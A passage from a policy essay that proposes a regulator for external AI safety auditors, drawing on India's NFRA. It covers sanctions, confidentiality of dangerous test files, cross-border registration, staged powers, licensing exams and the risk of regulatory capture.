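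A criminal charge, not a regulator's ban, brought Andersen down, and some clients may have left over Enron before the charge. After the collapse, GAO found no evidence in 2003 that competition in the audit market had suffered. GAO's 2008 review, as quoted by ProMarket, found that concentration "did not appear to be having a significant negative impact overall". But 82% of large companies told GAO for that review that they could choose among three firms at most.

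Andersen's clients could turn to four firms with tens of thousands of employees each. A developer that lost METR would have no comparable alternatives, and might use the shortage as an excuse to go without an audit.

The body should therefore usually bar people before it bars organisations. The NFRA did this at Reliance Capital, where it barred two partners but not their firm. The risk is that managers who pressed their staff for a lenient report may shift the blame to a junior colleague. If the body has to bar an organisation, the ban could cover only one kind of work, such as biology tests, and start after a few months so that another evaluator can take over. Because a fabricated audit is worse than none, an organisation that repeatedly invents results should still face a full ban, even if a developer then has no auditor for a while.

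### A regulator without a profession

Chambers' legal guide *International Fraud and Asset Tracing 2025* describes the NFRA as a body "over and above the existing framework" for accountants. Without that framework, the NFRA would have nobody to discipline and no list of charges to bring. AI evaluators include biologists, programmers and former hackers, and no institute has trained or admitted them as auditors.

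An AI body would need its own register of auditors, and the law would have to list the offences itself and define which work it covers. A sensible definition would include any report that a developer uses to meet a legal duty or a public commitment on safety. A graduate student who tests a public chatbot and posts the results would then not need to register, and nobody could use the rules to silence a critic.

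Brundage and colleagues propose training auditors through an accreditation programme with a basic tier in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and further endorsements in specialities such as biosecurity. They would still let unaccredited people do technical work in limited roles. They consider university researchers an especially promising source of auditors, since many already have the technical skills and could use the income.

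The body would have to handle minor complaints itself, because AI auditing has no equivalent of ICAI to take them. Its bans would also be weaker, because a barred evaluator might soon take a better-paid job at a developer, whereas a barred accountant loses a large part of the career they trained for. The law could at least stop developers from relying on a barred evaluator's tests in their safety reports. The lack of an established profession would also have an advantage, since there would be no second body to block new standards for years, as has happened with India's rules on group audits.

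### Files that are dangerous to read

Rule 17 of *The National Financial Reporting Authority Rules, 2018* requires the NFRA and everyone associated with it to keep the information they receive completely confidential, and lets the NFRA sign contracts for that purpose. That is probably enough to protect the pump-maker's invoices. But the answer key to a virology test could help a terrorist, and a developer's training methods could be worth billions to a rival. A regulator that kept copies of every evaluator's files would be an obvious target for foreign spies.

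The files should therefore stay with the evaluator or the developer, and inspectors should read them there. Inspectors could settle many charges without seeing anything dangerous. For example, they could use an access log to check whether Ridgeway's staff opened 60 records or 400, without reading the records themselves. Only specialists with security clearance would need to read the dangerous material. Brundage and colleagues suggest dividing sensitive material among several auditors, or having an AI model summarise it with the secrets left out. Dividing it seems safer for a disciplinary case, since an AI summary may omit a record the case depends on.

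Evaluators could also send the body a digital fingerprint of the file on the day they sign the report. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the file's contents, so changing a single line of a log would change the code. It costs almost nothing and reveals nothing about the contents. It would expose changes made to the file after signing, which the NFRA often can't detect, but not a log that was faked before then.

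If a case depended on dangerous material, the body would have to publish its order with a secret annex, and the accused would need a lawyer with security clearance, which can take months to get. Outsiders couldn't check whether the annex supported the verdict.

A more drastic answer is to keep private auditors away from the most sensitive work. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared nine auditing systems in high-risk industries and found that public bodies have a larger role where information is sensitive, claims are costly to verify and outsiders could suffer serious harm. They conclude that governments should be directly involved in safety-critical tests that need inside access to a model. Private firms could do tests from the outside and audits of governance and security, under public oversight. The study offers only modest support for this division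 because it describes how other industries divide the work but does not measure whether doing so improves audits.

### Auditors and developers in different countries

Suppose Ridgeway is in London, the developer is in San Francisco, and a hospital in Mumbai relies on the report. An Indian body could not search Ridgeway's office or stop it from working in Paris. The NFRA largely avoids this problem because it oversees the auditors of Indian companies, nearly all of whom are Indian accountants.

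Each country could instead apply its rules to any audit report used there. India might accept an audit as evidence of safety only if the evaluator had registered in India and agreed to open its files to Indian inspectors. The PCAOB already does much the same by registering foreign firms that audit companies listed in the United States, which allowed it to fine KPMG's Indian affiliate.

Some governments kept the PCAOB's inspectors out for years, and some would probably do the same to foreign inspectors of AI auditors. Registering in ten countries would also overwhelm an evaluator with six employees. A few friendly countries could share one register and let a single regulator lead each inspection. But India would then have to trust British inspectors, who might be lenient with a British evaluator.

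Brundage and colleagues' more ambitious plan would let several governments appoint and remove the board members of one oversight body. This would make it harder for any one government to control the body, but the governments would first have to agree on how to divide the seats. China develops many advanced models but has little outside assessment of them, and it seems unlikely to join early.

No version of the Indian design would let one country punish another's government testers. If the UK's AI Security Institute published a careless report, a foreign regulator could refuse to rely on it, but only British authorities could discipline anyone for it.

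### Adding powers in stages

When the NFRA opened, auditing standards already had the force of law. A regulator of AI auditors would have to start with fewer powers and gain more as standards for AI audits become established.

The oversight body could begin with a register as soon as governments start to rely on outside audits. That point is near under the White House Accord, which sets a deadline of 31 December 2026 for hiring auditors. Each evaluator would list its funders, its ties to developers and the people who sign its reports. It would also file a plan before each audit and keep the records for five years. After a few months' notice, the body could enforce the conduct rules and hold evaluators to the plans they filed.

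Inspections would come next, once the register held perhaps 20 finished audits and the body had hired people who had tested models themselves. Inspectors would criticise weak methods, but the law would forbid anyone to use those criticisms in a disciplinary case. An inspector who found invented trials would pass the evidence to a separate investigator. If there were 15 evaluators and each inspection took 20 working days, two full-time inspectors could inspect all of them every year. Testing the models is a much larger job, for which Stein and colleagues think public bodies in large jurisdictions may need hundreds of staff.

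Repeating an audit would cost far more, at $300,000 to $600,000 even at the lowest of the four assurance levels, so the body might manage two or three a year. The repeats would be worth the money because they would show which methods give the same result when different auditors use them.

The body needs to know this before it can punish anyone for technical failures. That power should start separately for each kind of test, once a neutral organisation has adopted a measurement standard and teams that follow it nearly always agree. Suppose two teams apply a draft standard for hacking tests to the same 20 models. If they reach the same conclusion on 19, the body could fairly hold an evaluator responsible for ignoring the standard. If they agree on only 12, the standard leaves too much to judgement to justify a ban. Hacking tests may meet this condition years before biology tests, where Meera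 and Tom can't agree on a comparison group. The power should cover only audits that begin after the standard takes effect.

Licensing should come last, because an official who has no way to test competence would have to judge applicants by their paperwork and reputation, which would favour the organisations that developers already hire. The FRONTIER Act would start with licensing, and there is a good argument for doing so. With only a register, an honest evaluator who doesn't know how to test a model could sign audits for years.

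Licensing should start when an exam has been shown to predict good work. Candidates might have a week to find 20 faults planted in an audit file, such as the wrong version of a model or a broken scoring program. The oversight body would then check whether candidates who passed did better in later audits, using audits that a second team had repeated. If the conclusions held up in nine out of ten audits by people who had passed and six out of ten by people who had failed, the exam would be measuring something useful. If the figure was eight out of ten for both groups, a licence would keep people out without improving audits. The exam would have to be voluntary at first, because the comparison requires people who failed and kept working. It could take many years because there are so few audits to repeat.

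### Would it do more harm than good?

Small non-profits might decide the work is no longer worth the trouble. Filing and inspections should be manageable. If they took 20 working days a year, a ten-person evaluator would lose about 1% of its time. The fear of legal costs is more serious. When GAO asked the accounting firms just below the largest four why they didn't audit more big companies, many named the risk of lawsuits and the price of insurance. Brundage and colleagues worry that AI auditors will turn down the riskiest models for the same reason, and that a developer might sue over an honest report that hurt its share price.

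One proposal is a "safe harbor", a legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice. The register would make this easier to run, because the law could protect evaluators who registered and followed the conduct rules. Small evaluators would then get something in return for the paperwork. The oversight body could also waive their fees and repay their legal costs when a case against them failed. The protection should not cover carelessness, or the victims of a bad audit might have nobody to sue.

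The objection about capture is harder to answer because most people who can judge an AI evaluation have worked for an evaluator or a developer, or would like to. Brundage and colleagues want many of the board's members to come from outside both industries, and want funding to come from several sources. Technical experts could advise the board without a vote, but evaluators would still have power because they are scarce.

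Ministers could also capture the body, particularly in a country trying to attract investment from AI companies. The government makes the NFRA's appointments and funds it, and an AI body should not copy that part of the design. Funding fixed for several years would help, as would a duty to publish the reasons for dropping a case. Neither would prevent favouritism, but outsiders would have a chance of noticing it.

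Registration might also make weak auditors look trustworthy, because "registered with the national authority" sounds like a mark of quality even if anyone can register by filling in a form. Gujarat went further and certified its pollution auditors, and their reports were still badly wrong. The law could ban auditors from advertising their registration and require every report to state on its first page that no regulator has tested the auditor's competence. Some readers will ignore the warning, but companies are already hiring auditors whose names will reassure the public, and at present no regulator could bar one of those auditors for inventing its results.
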